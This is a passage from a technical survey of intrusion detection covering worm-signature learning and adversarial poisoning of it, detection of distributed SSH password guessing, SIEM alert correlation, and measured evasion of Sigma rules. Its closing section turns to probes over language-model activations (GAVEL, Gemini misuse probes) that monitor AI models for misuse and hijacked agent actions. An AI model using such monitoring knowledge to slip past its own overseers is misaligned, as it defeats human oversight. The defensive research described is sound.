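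Li, Sanghi and colleagues, in *Hamsa* (2006), presented a faster successor to Polygraph whose signatures also specify how many times each token must occur. They proved limits on its false positives and misses that hold whatever else a worm's author puts in the worm, as long as the necessary tokens are rare enough in normal traffic. Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues, in *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities* (2007), tested both systems on a real flaw in an image-processing library where that condition fails. An attacker triggers this flaw by leaving out a part of the file that the image format requires, and a signature that only lists tokens to be found can't express that something is missing.

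The most distinctive remaining strings were incidental, especially the date and time that the web server attached to each file. The innocuous traffic predated the outbreak, so none of it carried those times. In the median trial, the conjunction, token-subsequence and Hamsa signatures missed every later copy. The best of these signatures still missed 82.7%, and the best Bayes signature missed 63.1%. The Bayes signature's two date tokens scored 7.8 and 8.3 against a threshold of 3.5, so either was enough for a match. A harmless image sent within the same few seconds would also have matched. Removing the dates would have caused more false positives, because the other tokens were common in harmless images.

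After choosing a signature, Hamsa adds every other token that the matched samples share, which lowers false positives without losing any of those samples. In a few cases, this step added detailed time stamps to a signature that had contained very little timing information, so the signature matched fewer copies.

### When the samples are misleading

These failures happened without anyone trying to mislead the signature learner. Newsome, Karp and Song found in *Paragraph* (2006) that an adversary who controls the content of the worm samples can prevent or severely delay the learning of an accurate signature, even if every sample is correctly labelled. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues found in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006) that Polygraph could fail to reliably produce useful signatures when deliberate noise made up half of the suspicious pool, although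 it had tolerated 80% ordinary noise.

Better pattern-finding can't fully solve this. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that, under common assumptions, an adversary can force any method that learns signatures by extracting patterns to make a minimum number of mistakes. They also identified conditions that lower this minimum.

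Some proposed remedies keep pattern extraction and improve its inputs. Polygraph suggested generating all three signature types and using whichever has the fewest errors. Perdisci and colleagues proposed sorting suspicious flows more accurately by combining network sensors with sensors on the computers themselves. Newsome and colleagues recommended using learning methods with proven limits on their mistakes and taking samples from sources the adversary doesn't control.

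They also recommended running the vulnerable program and observing which parts of a message cause the compromise, to separate necessary signs from incidental ones. ShieldGen, a system from 2007, relaxes one condition of an attack at a time and checks whether the attack still succeeds. Changing a time stamp makes no difference, so the time stamp isn't necessary. Van Gundy and colleagues thought ShieldGen could probably handle the image flaw too. That attack only works if the file's transparency data is longer than 256 bytes, and they expected ShieldGen to find this limit. A signature that checks the length would catch every attack without flagging any correctly formatted image. Whether ShieldGen would also find that the missing part matters depends on which variations it tries.

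### Signatures tied to the vulnerability

Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, defined the ideal signature without reference to any worm. Take a program P and a condition c that describes unsafe behaviour, such as writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The signature should match exactly the set

{x : running P on input x satisfies c}.

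Suppose a program reserves space for a four-character name but copies in names of any length. Every name of five or more characters triggers the flaw, so the signature only has to check the length. The signature contains no strings from the attack, and a worm can't evade it by changing its own content.

The exact signature is a program, a cut-down copy of P with the safety check built in, and it may run for an unlimited time. Brumley and colleagues therefore also derived two simpler forms. One is a list of logical constraints, which can always be checked in finite time but covers only a fixed number of passes through each loop. The other is a regular expression, a text pattern that existing intrusion detection systems can match quickly, but it can't, for example, verify a checksum. In general, neither simpler form can avoid both false positives and misses, and the team chose to accept misses.

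Their prototype needed only one sample of an attack. Its signature for the BIND flaw raised no false alarms on a million DNS requests, and its signature for ATPhttpd took little more than a second to generate. But the ATPhttpd signature still relied on some incidental features of the sample. Two kinds of web request can trigger the flaw, and the signature covers only the kind in the sample, because the prototype analysed only the path that the sample took through the program. Analysing all paths worked on a 15-line example, but the library functions in the two real servers were too large to analyse this way. Caballero, Liang and colleagues later built a tool, Elcano, whose signatures cover many more of the paths to a flaw.

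This approach is also harder to deploy. Polygraph needs only recorded traffic, and one monitor can protect a network of different machines. A vulnerability signature requires a copy of the vulnerable program, a formal description of the type of flaw, and a way of detecting the first attack.

### Rules written by language models

Detection rules written by language models still commonly match fixed strings. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the rules that language models generated relied purely on matching content. Such rules can still work against code that varies. *The Infinite Mutation Engine* (2026) reports that one fixed string was enough to match all 100 AI-generated variants of a program at some stages of the experiment. But the shared strings came from fixed connections between the program's parts, and a program with a different design needn't contain them.

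*RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses language-model agents to write rules for Suricata, an intrusion detection system, from malware traffic. The agents repair any rule that has faulty syntax, doesn't match the traffic it came from, or raises false alarms on harmless traffic. A rule that requires an unnecessary token could pass all three checks, because the token is present in the source traffic and makes false alarms less likely. Detecting this mistake requires new samples of the same malware, or a test of whether the attack still works without the token.

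## Login-failure limits and password guessing from many machines

Unlike a connection that matches a worm signature, a single failed login is weak evidence of an attack, because people mistype passwords, forget them and leave old ones in scripts. Defenders therefore count failures over a period, usually separately for each network address. The best-documented cases involve SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a server remotely. Machines constantly try common usernames and passwords on any SSH server open to the internet.

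### Limits for each source

Zeek, an open-source network monitor, includes a typical threshold rule in its published scripts. The script counts failed SSH connections from each source address and keeps a record of failures for 30 minutes. By default, it raises a notice after 30 failures from one address. Blocking the address is a separate step. The script raises a second notice if a flagged address later logs in successfully, which may mean one of the guesses was right.

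Other tools set lower limits or require more than one signal. By default, Fail2ban, a widely used blocking tool, blocks an address for ten minutes after five failed logins within ten minutes. Elastic's *Potential Password Spraying Attack via SSH*, a public detection rule, requires at least 30 login events and more than ten different usernames from the same address within its time window.

Suppose a site normally has 500 login attempts a day, of which 35 fail, and it blocks any source with more than five failures. If one machine makes 300 wrong guesses in a day, the site blocks it at the sixth. If 300 machines make one wrong guess each, the site blocks none of them. The site-wide total would be 335 failures, nearly ten times the normal level, but no rule applies to that total. Zeek's second notice doesn't help either, because a correct guess would come from an address that the script never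 flagged.

*Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) reports that a server received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses, and never more than 20 an hour in total. A university then sent in logs from about the same time, which showed 600 attempts from 184 addresses, 98 of which also appeared in the first server's logs. Each had made only a few attempts, and the overlap between the two sites was much better evidence of coordination than any single address's activity.

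### Counting failures across the whole site

Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for such campaigns in login records from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The records run from January 2005 to December 2012 and cover 2,243 servers, 4,364 users and 12.9 million login attempts, 5.4 million of which used passwords.

The researchers first removed the easy cases, addresses that failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour without logging in. Legitimate users rarely failed more than ten times before succeeding, and those who failed more than 20 times all had misconfigured scripts. This step removed 7,476 addresses, which averaged 383 attempts each. Any guessing left in the data had stayed under a reasonable per-source limit.

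Javed and Paxson then divided the remaining password logins into batches of 100 consecutive attempts, regardless of who made them or on which server. The laboratory's logins filled about five batches a day. They used a fixed number of attempts rather than a fixed period because failure rates from small samples are unreliable. Two failures in four attempts could easily be due to chance, but 25 in 50 probably aren't. Batches also fill sooner during a fast attack, so the detector can react sooner.

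The detector needs a model of how often ordinary users fail to log in so that it can identify unusual batches. Javed and Paxson estimated this after removing addresses that never logged in successfully, one password guesser that had broken in, and long-running automated scripts. In the 2005 to 2008 data, batches averaged 7 failures, with a standard deviation of 4.24.

If every login had the same independent 7% chance of failing, the failures would follow a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of only 2.55. The real numbers vary more because some users fail more often than others, and because someone who has forgotten a password is likely to fail again. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, in which the failure rate itself varies from batch to batch. The probability of k failures in n logins is

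C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function and α and β describe how the failure rate varies. The mean and standard deviation above correspond to an α of about 3.9 and a β of about 51. These values imply a correlation of only 0.018 between two logins in the same batch, but that is enough to nearly triple the variance.

Under this model, about 3% of ordinary batches contain 17 or more failures. A simple limit of 17 failures per batch would therefore cause about one false alarm a week.

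### A running total of small excesses

Javed and Paxson wanted to detect attacks that raise the average from 7 failures per batch to 17. They used a cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which adds up small excesses over many batches. If Yₙ is the number of failures in batch n, the running total is

S₀ = 0, Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Yₙ − 7 − 5).

The 7 is the normal average, and the 5 is an allowance equal to half the increase the detector is meant to catch. The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit H, set at 20. Batches with 6, 9 and 11 failures leave the total at zero. Five batches with 17 failures each raise the total to 5, 10, 15, 20 and then 25, which triggers the alarm. A single batch with 33 failures would trigger it immediately.

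The beta-binomial model also predicts how long the detector runs between false alarms and how quickly it finds an attack of the chosen size. The times in the table assume five batches a day.

| Limit H | Average time between false alarms | Batches needed to detect an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 batches (2 days) | 1 |
| 10 | 144 batches (1 month) | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 batches (2 years) | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 batches (55 years) | 7 |

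The paper gives the false-alarm rate at H = 20 as two a year, or 16 over the whole period, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. The model predicts one false alarm every 3,720 batches. At five batches a day, that is one about every two years, or only about four in eight years. When Javed and Paxson ran the detector on the cleaned data, it raised 12, fewer than the 16 they expected but three times what their model predicts. One possible reason is that the calculation treats successive batches as independent, although a user with a forgotten password can cause failures in several batches in a row. The failure rate also changed from year to year.

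Even 12 false alarms in eight years is a small burden. The main weakness of this approach is that it misses small attacks, whose failures are hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. An attack that adds fewer than five failures per batch doesn't push the total upward over time, so the detector would find it only by luck. Javed and Paxson estimate that up to 45 guesses a day could go undetected. That estimate is too high for a sustained attack, since nine extra failures per batch still add four to the total each time. But lowering the allowance to find smaller attacks would also let failures from ordinary bad days add up to false alarms.

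A defender can also look for successful logins by the wrong person that result from a quiet campaign. In *Detecting Credential Compromise in Enterprise Networks*, Javed (2016) built a detector for unusual successful logins at the same laboratory, based partly on each user's history. It raised two or three alarms a week, and the operators considered the top tenth suspicious enough to contact the user.

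### Finding the machines that took part

A site-wide alarm indicates that someone is probably guessing passwords but doesn't identify the machines involved. Legitimate users also fail to log in during an attack, and three failures from one user look much like three from an attacking machine. An AI provider that pools evidence from several accounts has the same difficulty.

Javed and Paxson first checked whether a single source explained each alarm by removing the address with the most failures and running the test again. About three quarters of the flagged periods no longer triggered an alarm, so they discarded these as the work of one machine.

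For the remaining periods, the researchers removed users who were probably legitimate. If someone had previously logged in from the same address with the same username, a new failure was most likely a mistyped password. If the earlier login used a name that differed by one character, the new username was probably a typo. On attack days, the first check removed about 100 pairs of address and username, while the second removed fewer than two. Neither check identifies a legitimate user who connects from a new address.

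They then looked for signs of coordination among the remaining addresses. They drew a graph linking each address to the servers and usernames it had tried, and searched for groups of addresses with the same targets. They treated very small groups as legitimate users or unrelated guessers. This step was manual, which was practical because there were so few periods to examine. Javed and Paxson argue that some reliance on rules of thumb is almost unavoidable here. If defenders could confidently recognise an attacking machine on its own, they wouldn't need to count across sources.

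Over eight years, the first step flagged 99 periods of apparently distributed guessing, of which nine were false alarms. That share is far below the 50% that was enough to destroy operators' trust in the studies Axelsson relied on. In 62 of the 90 real attack periods, the machines targeted a common set of servers. In 25, their common target was the username "root", the standard administrator account. The other three had no clear common target. Javed and Paxson combined periods that seemed to belong together into 35 campaigns, involving 9,306 machines. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently not noticed one of them.

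The procedure wrongly classified 37 machines as attackers, about one for every 250 it flagged. The real number may be higher, because Javed and Paxson had no independent list of attackers. They generally took a flagged machine to be an attacker if it never logged in successfully, then or later, so a legitimate user who gave up would count as a correct detection. Without such a list, nobody knows how many campaigns the detector missed.

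A limit on each source's total attempts across the site would have caught a large fraction of the 35 campaigns, without combining counts from different sources. The machines made only about two attempts an hour on each server, too few for a server-by-server limit to catch, but they tried so many servers that their site-wide totals were high.

Javed and Paxson name three campaigns that would also have stayed under a site-wide limit for each source. In one, 1,734 machines tried only five servers, at fewer than six attempts an hour each. In another, 88 machines tried six usernames, all belonging to real accounts at the laboratory. That campaign didn't appear in records from any of the four other sites they checked, so it almost certainly targeted the laboratory.

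### Blocking by username

Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Where The Wild Things Are*, studied four years of logs from about 500 servers at CloudLab, a research cloud. The logs recorded 427 million login attempts from 840,000 addresses. The researchers treated any address that had ever logged in successfully as legitimate and the other 99% as attackers.

In the logs, 1% of the attacking addresses made 78% of the failed attempts, and 22% made 99%, so per-source blocking could stop most attempts by blocking a minority of the addresses. Stopping the last 1% of attempts would require blocking nearly five times as many addresses. Lower limits would affect legitimate users, since every legitimate username in the logs had at least one failure. Singh and colleagues also compared attacking and legitimate addresses by the number of attempts, usernames and target machines for each address, and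 the legitimate addresses fell almost entirely within the attackers' range.

The usernames were much more informative. Many attacking addresses tried the same or nearly the same lists of names, such as default accounts for routers and databases. Singh and colleagues collected the names in these shared lists and removed any that belonged to real users. Their system, Dictionary-Based Blocking, permanently blocks an address the first time it fails to log in with a name on the list. Addresses are compared when the list is compiled, so one attempt is then enough to judge a new address.

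The system was tested on separate logs from three CloudLab sites, covering ten weeks and 213 million login attempts. The sites had 6,189 legitimate addresses in total.

| Rule | Attack attempts blocked | Legitimate addresses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary-Based Blocking | 99.5% | 40 |
| Fail2ban, default (five failures) | 66.1% | 217 |
| Fail2ban, one failure | 85.2% | 1,051 |

Part of the difference arises because Fail2ban lifted its blocks after ten minutes in these tests. When Singh and colleagues made Fail2ban block addresses permanently after one failure, it stopped at least as many attempts as the username list did. But it also blocked more legitimate addresses, so the list's advantage is that it makes such a strict limit tolerable.

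The list also took little work to maintain. It grew from about 200 names per site to 460 over ten weeks. Logs from a single server produced a list almost as good as logs from all of them. A list from one site also worked well at the others, so sites could share usernames without sharing anyone's address.

In a three-week trial of the new system on a cluster of about 400 machines, failed login attempts fell to 16,500 a day, from 80,600 a day in the three weeks before. These attempts had got past the cluster's existing defences, a per-source limit and lists of known bad addresses. Because the trial compared two different periods, changes in the attackers' activity may account for some of the drop. Two legitimate users complained about the old limit and none about the new system.

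Dictionary-Based Blocking misses different attacks than a site-wide count does. It ignores failures under valid local usernames, since those users also mistype their passwords, so it would not have flagged the Berkeley campaign that tried six real usernames. Singh and colleagues designed it to catch attackers who try many machines or many usernames, and they state that it isn't meant for a short attack on a single facility.

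### Innocent sources and shared addresses

A network address doesn't reliably identify one person, because an attacker can use thousands of addresses and hundreds of people in an office or university can share one. Some legitimate CloudLab addresses seemed to have logins under dozens of usernames, probably because many people shared them. If one machine behind a shared address guesses passwords, blocking the address also blocks everyone else who uses it.

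Treating neighbouring addresses as one unit groups more of an attack's attempts together but makes this problem worse. OpenSSH, the most common SSH server software, takes this approach in its built-in penalties. After repeated failures, the server temporarily refuses connections from the address and any others in the same network block, whose size the administrator sets. These penalties have been on by default since version 9.8, according to the release notes that FreeBSD distributes.

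The defaults are strict enough to affect ordinary work. In *(PerSource)Penalties default perhaps too aggressive?*, Candler (2025) replied to an administrator who had triggered a penalty with a routine command for installing login keys. Three failed logins are enough to trigger a penalty by default, according to an estimate later in the thread.

*SSHafe* (2026) proposes protecting the targeted account instead of blocking the source. Its system uses a machine-learning model to look for password guessing and blocks the account under attack. This groups guesses against one account together, wherever they come from. The owner then needs a safe way back in, so the system also includes a method for replacing the password.

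### Grouping attackers by behaviour

More recently, researchers have tried to recognise coordinated machines by their behaviour. Abdollahi, Asadi and Ricci, in *NOD* (2026), reduced 89 million login attempts over 68 days to 77,886 profiles, one for each source address. Each profile mainly records how many attempts the source made, how many usernames it tried and how many machines it targeted.

They measured how far each profile lay from the average using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for any correlation among the three numbers. A source can therefore stand out for combining, say, very many usernames with very few targets. The first pass picked out 5,186 unusual sources, which had made 67% of all attempts. A second pass over these picked out 72 extreme ones, few enough for an analyst to examine individually.

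Four of the extreme sources tried the same 1,001 usernames. Most of the sources from the first pass used around 2,000 usernames and attacked 400 to 600 machines, and the whole group paused for the same single day. Abdollahi and colleagues think it was probably a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control, with more than 5,000 members.

This method helps more with attribution than with detecting quiet campaigns. The sources from the first pass averaged about 11,500 attempts each, or 170 a day, so they were conspicuous. A source that makes only one or two guesses looks much like thousands of others, and the method does not pick it out. Abdollahi and colleagues treat similar behaviour as a lead that needs outside confirmation, since unrelated attackers may be using the same tool or list of names.

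## Alert correlation when one step of an attack goes unseen

Password guessing produces many copies of the same event, while a longer intrusion produces a few events of different kinds. For example, an attacker might scan a network, break into a web server and then gain administrator rights on it. Different sensors may record these steps, and each alert is easy to overlook on its own. *Alert correlation* joins such alerts into one account of the attack.

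Many organisations do this with a *security information and event management* (SIEM) system. It collects logs from firewalls, servers, office computers and intrusion detectors, converts them to a common format, checks them against rules and shows the resulting alerts to analysts. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues explain in *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) that SIEM systems rely mainly on expert-written rules because methods that look for unusual behaviour often produce far too many false alerts.

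### Rules by count, co-occurrence and sequence

Sigma is an open format for detection rules that works with many SIEM products. A basic Sigma rule checks one event at a time. According to *Sigma Rules*, a documentation page from the security company Sekoia, a correlation rule lists the basic rules it depends on, a time window of up to 24 hours, and any fields the events must share, such as a username.

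Some correlation rules count events, like the login-failure limits in the previous section. Others require different events to occur together. One of Sekoia's examples raises an alert when the same user runs two common reconnaissance commands on the same machine within a minute, in either order. A sequence rule also requires the right order, as in another of the page's examples:

| Part of the rule | Setting |
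|---|---|
| First event | A remote machine logs in to an internal machine |
| Second event | The internal machine opens a connection back to the remote machine |
| Order | The login must come first |
| Window | Five minutes |

This is a conjunctive rule with two extra conditions, order and time.

The difference between co-occurrence and sequence is easy to miss. Google Cloud's *Match section syntax* includes an example described as detecting a failed login followed by a successful one within 30 minutes. Its condition only requires both events, in either order, so a user who logs in at 9:00 and mistypes a password at 9:20 also meets it.

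Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules* describes rules that match sequences of raw events or sequences of alerts from other rules. Both kinds raise an alert only once the full sequence is present. Rules can also detect the absence of an expected event, such as a login without a logout. If the log record of the expected event is lost, such a rule raises a false alarm instead of missing an attack.

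### From seven alerts to one report

Correlation rules work only if the alerts are comparable. *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (Valeur, Vigna and colleagues, 2004) divides the correlation process into ten stages and illustrates it with a web server attack that produces seven alerts. Two network sensors each report a port scan. A network sensor and a sensor on the web server both report the break-in. A third kind of sensor, which monitors the machine itself, reports two attempts to gain administrator rights. The seventh alert is for an unrelated worm that attacks software the server doesn't run.

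| Stage | What it does | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Converts alerts to one format | The two scan alerts get the same name |
| Preprocessing | Fills in missing details and the type of attack | Alerts from the server get a source and target |
| Fusion | Merges reports of one event by different sensors | The two scan alerts become one |
| Verification | Checks whether the attack could have worked | The worm alert drops out |
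| Thread reconstruction | Joins alerts with the same source and target | The scan joins the network alert for the break-in, and the two attempts to gain rights join each other |
| Session reconstruction | Links network alerts to alerts from the attacked machine | The web server's own alert joins the break-in |
| Focus recognition | Finds one source with many targets, or the reverse | None |
| Multistep correlation | Looks for known sequences of attacks | The groups become one report |
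| Impact analysis and prioritisation (two stages) | Rank the result by the likely damage | The report gets a priority |

Most stages require exact matches. Fusion, for example, merges two alerts only if they are at most two seconds apart and match in every other field they share.

Each stage reduced the number of alerts by different amounts on different data sets. Fusion removed 28% of the alerts from a hacking contest where two sensors covered the same traffic, but few from the other data sets. Thread reconstruction removed 99% in a class exercise with a lot of password guessing. On two decoy machines connected to the internet, verification marked 97% of about 260,000 alerts as unsuccessful attacks. None of the data sets came with a list of which alerts belonged together, so Valeur and colleagues judged by hand whether the groupings were correct.

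An error in an early stage of alert correlation can make a later one fail. On one simulated data set, multistep correlation found six attacks when preprocessing had labelled the alerts correctly and none when it hadn't. The sensors had reported every step the rule needed, but the rule couldn't match them. Verification carries a similar risk, because an alert it wrongly discards can't form part of a sequence.

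### What one missing alert does

One of the multistep rules looks for a scan, then a break-in, then a gain in rights on the same machines. Only a scan can open a case. A break-in advances the case only if a scan came before it, and a gain in rights advances it only after a break-in. The case closes after 20 minutes without another alert about the same machines. The pseudocode that Valeur and colleagues published leads to these results:

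| Alerts that arrive | What the analyst receives |
|---|---|
| Scan, break-in, gain in rights | One joined report |
| Scan, break-in | One joined report |
| Scan, gain in rights | Two separate alerts |
| Break-in, gain in rights | Two separate alerts |

The rule still joins the alerts if the last step goes undetected, but not if the scan or break-in does. In the bottom row, the sensors reported the two most serious steps of the attack, but the rule doesn't join them because the sensors missed the least serious one. The analyst still receives both alerts, but would receive nothing from a SIEM system that shows only completed sequences.

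A rule that requires an alert for every step is more likely to miss an attack with more steps. If the detectors are independent and each has a recall of 0.9, the rule's recall falls from the 0.73 calculated earlier for three steps to 0.53 for six.

### Joining alerts that only partly match

An alternative is to score how similar two alerts are. Valdes and Skinner (2001), in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, compared each new alert with existing groups of alerts, feature by feature. The features include the attacker's address, the target, the class of attack and the time. Each feature gets a similarity from 0 to 1 and a weight, the *expectation of similarity*, which is high if related alerts ought to agree on that feature. The overall score is the weighted average

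SIM(X, Y) = Σⱼ Eⱼ · SIM(Xⱼ, Yⱼ) / Σⱼ Eⱼ,

where X is the existing group, Y is the new alert and Eⱼ is the weight of feature j. The new alert joins the most similar group if the score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise starts a new group.

Suppose a new alert has the same target as an earlier group (similarity 1, weight 1), a neighbouring attacker address (0.8, weight 0.5), a different but related attack class (0.6, weight 0.4) and a time three hours later (0.5, weight 0.1). The weighted average is 1.69/2 = 0.845. A rule that required identical addresses would reject the match.

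Valdes and Skinner also let the defender set a minimum similarity for any feature, below which the overall score becomes zero. Setting the minimum to 1 for the attacker's address would therefore require that address to match exactly, like an exact rule. They used strict minimums to group repeated alerts from one sensor and looser ones to connect the stages of an attack.

In three weeks of live traffic, the method reduced 4,439 alerts to 604 groups. One group combined ten small scans of eleven machines, made from two similar addresses over six days. In a simulated attack lasting 15 minutes, the method reduced more than 1,000 alerts to about 60, mainly by grouping false alarms about ordinary file transfers. These figures measure how much less an analyst has to read, but not how often the method joined unrelated alerts. The method's weights came from expert judgement, whereas the likelihood-ratio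 fusion described earlier uses measured frequencies.

Partial matching helps with missing steps because it compares only the alerts that exist. It can group a scan with a later privilege escalation even if no sensor reported the break-in between them. But the score doesn't show how the attacker got from one to the other, or whether the two events were related.

### Inferring the missing step

In *Building Attack Scenarios through Integration of Complementary Alert Correlation Methods*, Ning, Xu and colleagues (2004) combined similarity between alerts with knowledge of how attacks depend on each other. Experts list each known attack type's *prerequisites*, the conditions it needs to succeed, and its *consequences*, the conditions it may create. For example, a scan can reveal a vulnerable service, a break-in requires that service and gives the attacker access to the machine, and remote commands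 require that access. The method links two alerts when a consequence of the earlier one matches a prerequisite of the later one, and the links form a graph of the attack.

If the sensors miss the break-in, the graph splits in two. The scan is in one part and the remote commands are in the other, with nothing to explain how the attacker got access. The method then looks for an explanation:

1. It finds two graphs that contain similar alerts, such as alerts about the same target.
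2. It lists the known attack types that could connect an alert in one graph to a later alert in the other.
3. It checks the addresses. The break-in must have the same target as the scan, and that machine must be the source or target of the remote commands. Otherwise the method drops the explanation.
4. It checks the recorded network traffic between the two alerts. If the machine had no file-transfer traffic in that period, nobody broke in through its file-transfer service.
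5. It merges guesses that could refer to the same attack, because they have the same type, consistent addresses and overlapping times.

Ning and colleagues tested this on a simulated intrusion that MIT Lincoln Laboratory published in 2000. The attacker probes a network, breaks into three machines, installs software for flooding other sites with traffic, and then floods one. The researchers deleted every alert for the break-ins, which split the attack across several graphs and some isolated alerts.

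On traffic from inside the network, the method merged about 300 guesses into 16. Three were the deleted break-ins, correctly linked to the other alerts. Two were attacks that never happened, including one through file transfer, although the paper also reports that the traffic check had ruled out all such guesses. The other eleven were extra remote commands that the method couldn't merge with anything. On traffic from the network's outer zone, it made four guesses, and three were the deleted break-ins.

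Such guesses are useful leads for an investigator, but a system that raised an alarm for each one would often be wrong. The test also favoured the method, because the deleted attack was on its list of known types. Ning and colleagues intended the method for unrecognised variants of known attacks and state that it fails if every attack in a sequence is unknown. The method also needs an alert on each side of the gap, so it can't infer a missing first or last step. They consider the traffic check better suited to later analysis than to live detection, because it has to examine every record between the two alerts.

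### Misses inherited from single-event rules

Ning and colleagues created the gap themselves by deleting alerts, whereas Uetz and colleagues measured how easily gaps can arise in rules that organisations use. They examined all 292 rules for program starts on Windows that were in the public Sigma collection in February 2021. For each rule, they tried to reproduce the activity it describes, then looked for a way to do exactly the same thing without triggering any Sigma rule.

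| Result | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Fully evaded | 110 |
| Partly evaded | 19 |
| Evasion possible but unconfirmed | 51 |
| Faulty rule | 12 |
| No evasion found | 100 |

A rule counts as partly evaded if it has several alternative conditions and the researchers could avoid at least one of them but not all. The faulty rules missed what they were meant to detect even without evasion. Uetz and colleagues argue that rewriting the rules can't solve the problem, because no rule can practically cover every variation of an attack.

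All 292 are single-event rules, and the study didn't test correlation rules. But a correlation rule gets all its information from the rules beneath it. If a basic rule misses its event, a count stays one too low and a sequence lacks a step. A three-step sequence built from three of the 292 rules chosen at random would have about a 76% chance of including at least one fully evadable rule. People choose rules for a purpose, so this isn't an estimate for real sequences, but it shows how quickly the risk grows as a sequence uses more rules.

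### Events that resemble a rule without matching it

Uetz and colleagues proposed *adaptive misuse detection*, which looks for events that resemble a rule without matching it. Their system, AMIDES, runs alongside the ordinary rules, and an alert from either is enough, so the combination still catches everything the ordinary rules would.

AMIDES breaks the command that starts a program into words and gives rare words more weight. It then trains a classifier to separate the search terms in the Sigma rules from commands in the organisation's own harmless activity. It raises an alert if the classifier groups a new command with the rules' search terms. Further classifiers, one for each rule, then rank the rules by how closely the command resembles them, so the analyst knows what kind of attack to look for.

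The researchers trained AMIDES on two weeks of events from an organisation with more than 50,000 users and tested it on the next two weeks of events plus 512 evasions of their own. AMIDES detected 358 of the evasions, a recall of 70%, and raised no false alerts on 74.4 million harmless events. The evaded rule was among its top ten suggestions for 95% of the detected evasions. A version trained on real examples of the attacks, instead of the text of the rules, did no better.

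A more sensitive setting raised recall to 75%, but only about one alert in ten was real. The system found about 26 more evasions but produced roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks. Those false alerts would occur even if nobody attacked, and a real two-week period would probably contain far fewer than 512 evasions.

The lack of false alerts at the default setting may also depend on the network. The events came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and a few related applications, with only 266 different program names in four weeks. Ordinary office computers probably run a wider range of software, which would make harmless commands harder to separate from the rules. Recall fell when the researchers left some evasions in the supposedly harmless training data, although AMIDES still caught many evasions.

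AMIDES can't detect an entirely new type of attack, and Uetz and colleagues left it to later research to study attacks designed to evade AMIDES itself. AMIDES also checks only one event at a time. A correlation rule could use AMIDES alerts to fill in a missing step, but the study didn't test this.

### Judging an event by its history

Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, added a machine-learning module to Wazuh, a free SIEM system. For each event it classifies, the module retrieves up to 30 earlier events from the same network address. It counts the web server's successful and failed responses, signs of seven known attack techniques, and the number of times the most active rule has fired. The module doesn't require any particular step, so a missing event changes the counts only slightly, whereas a sequence rule would stop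 at the missing step.

The module is a cascade in which one classifier separates attacks from normal traffic and a second assigns each suspected attack to one of six types. Without history, four methods based on decision trees had F1 scores of about 0.705 at separating attacks from normal traffic. The F1 score combines recall with the share of alarms that are real and has a maximum of 1. With history, the four methods scored between 0.947 and 0.967, while a simpler linear method improved only from 0.771 to 0.800.

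The module looks even better against Wazuh's own rules, but the comparison depends on how detection is defined. On average across the six attack types, the module labelled 95.8% of events correctly, and Wazuh's rules labelled 5.8% correctly. For password guessing, Wazuh's figure was zero. These figures count a Wazuh alert only if it names the type of attack. Wazuh did raise some kind of alert for 85.8% of the password-guessing events, which would be enough to make an analyst look.

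Alboushy and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound because of how they made the test data. Each type of attack came from its own network address, and the researchers used the addresses to label the events. An address's history is therefore almost enough to determine the label, and the classifiers may have learned to recognise the test machines instead of the attacks. The random split between training and test data makes this more likely, since events from the same attack session ended up in both.

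The traffic was unrealistic in other ways. All of it went to one deliberately vulnerable web shop, a script generated the normal visits, and 86% of the events were attacks. The module wrongly flagged 12 of about 1,270 normal events in the test. At that rate, a million normal events would produce about 9,400 false alarms. When the researchers trained a model on three types of attack and tested it on three others, its F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.465. Retraining on labelled examples of all six raised the score to 0.811 on a mixture of them.

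A new address has little history, which biases the module towards treating its first events as normal. An attack from many addresses would prolong this problem because each address would have its own short history, but the test data contain no such attack.

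## Boolean rules over a language model's internal activations

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues showed in *GAVEL* (2026) that correlation rules can also work on a language model's internal activations instead of log records. They borrowed the approach from intrusion detection, where defenders write and share readable rules for tools such as Snort.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called *activations*, which depend on the surrounding text as well as the token itself. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses activations to estimate whether a text has some property, such as containing a threat. Developers train it on activations from texts with and without that property.

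Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini models that graded the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed the probes Google now uses against misuse of Gemini. *AASE* (2026) monitors activations for harmful content, hijacked actions by AI agents and breaches of company policy.

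Developers usually train such detectors on broad collections of misuse. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that this leads to false alarms. For example, a detector trained on hate speech may flag a harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. GAVEL instead detects smaller pieces of behaviour, called *cognitive elements*, and a written rule specifies which combinations count as a violation. The researchers defined 23: seven directives to the user (such as clicking a link), three tasks (such as creating content), six kinds of behaviour (such as making threats) and seven topics (such as taxation).

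### From training sentences to a rule

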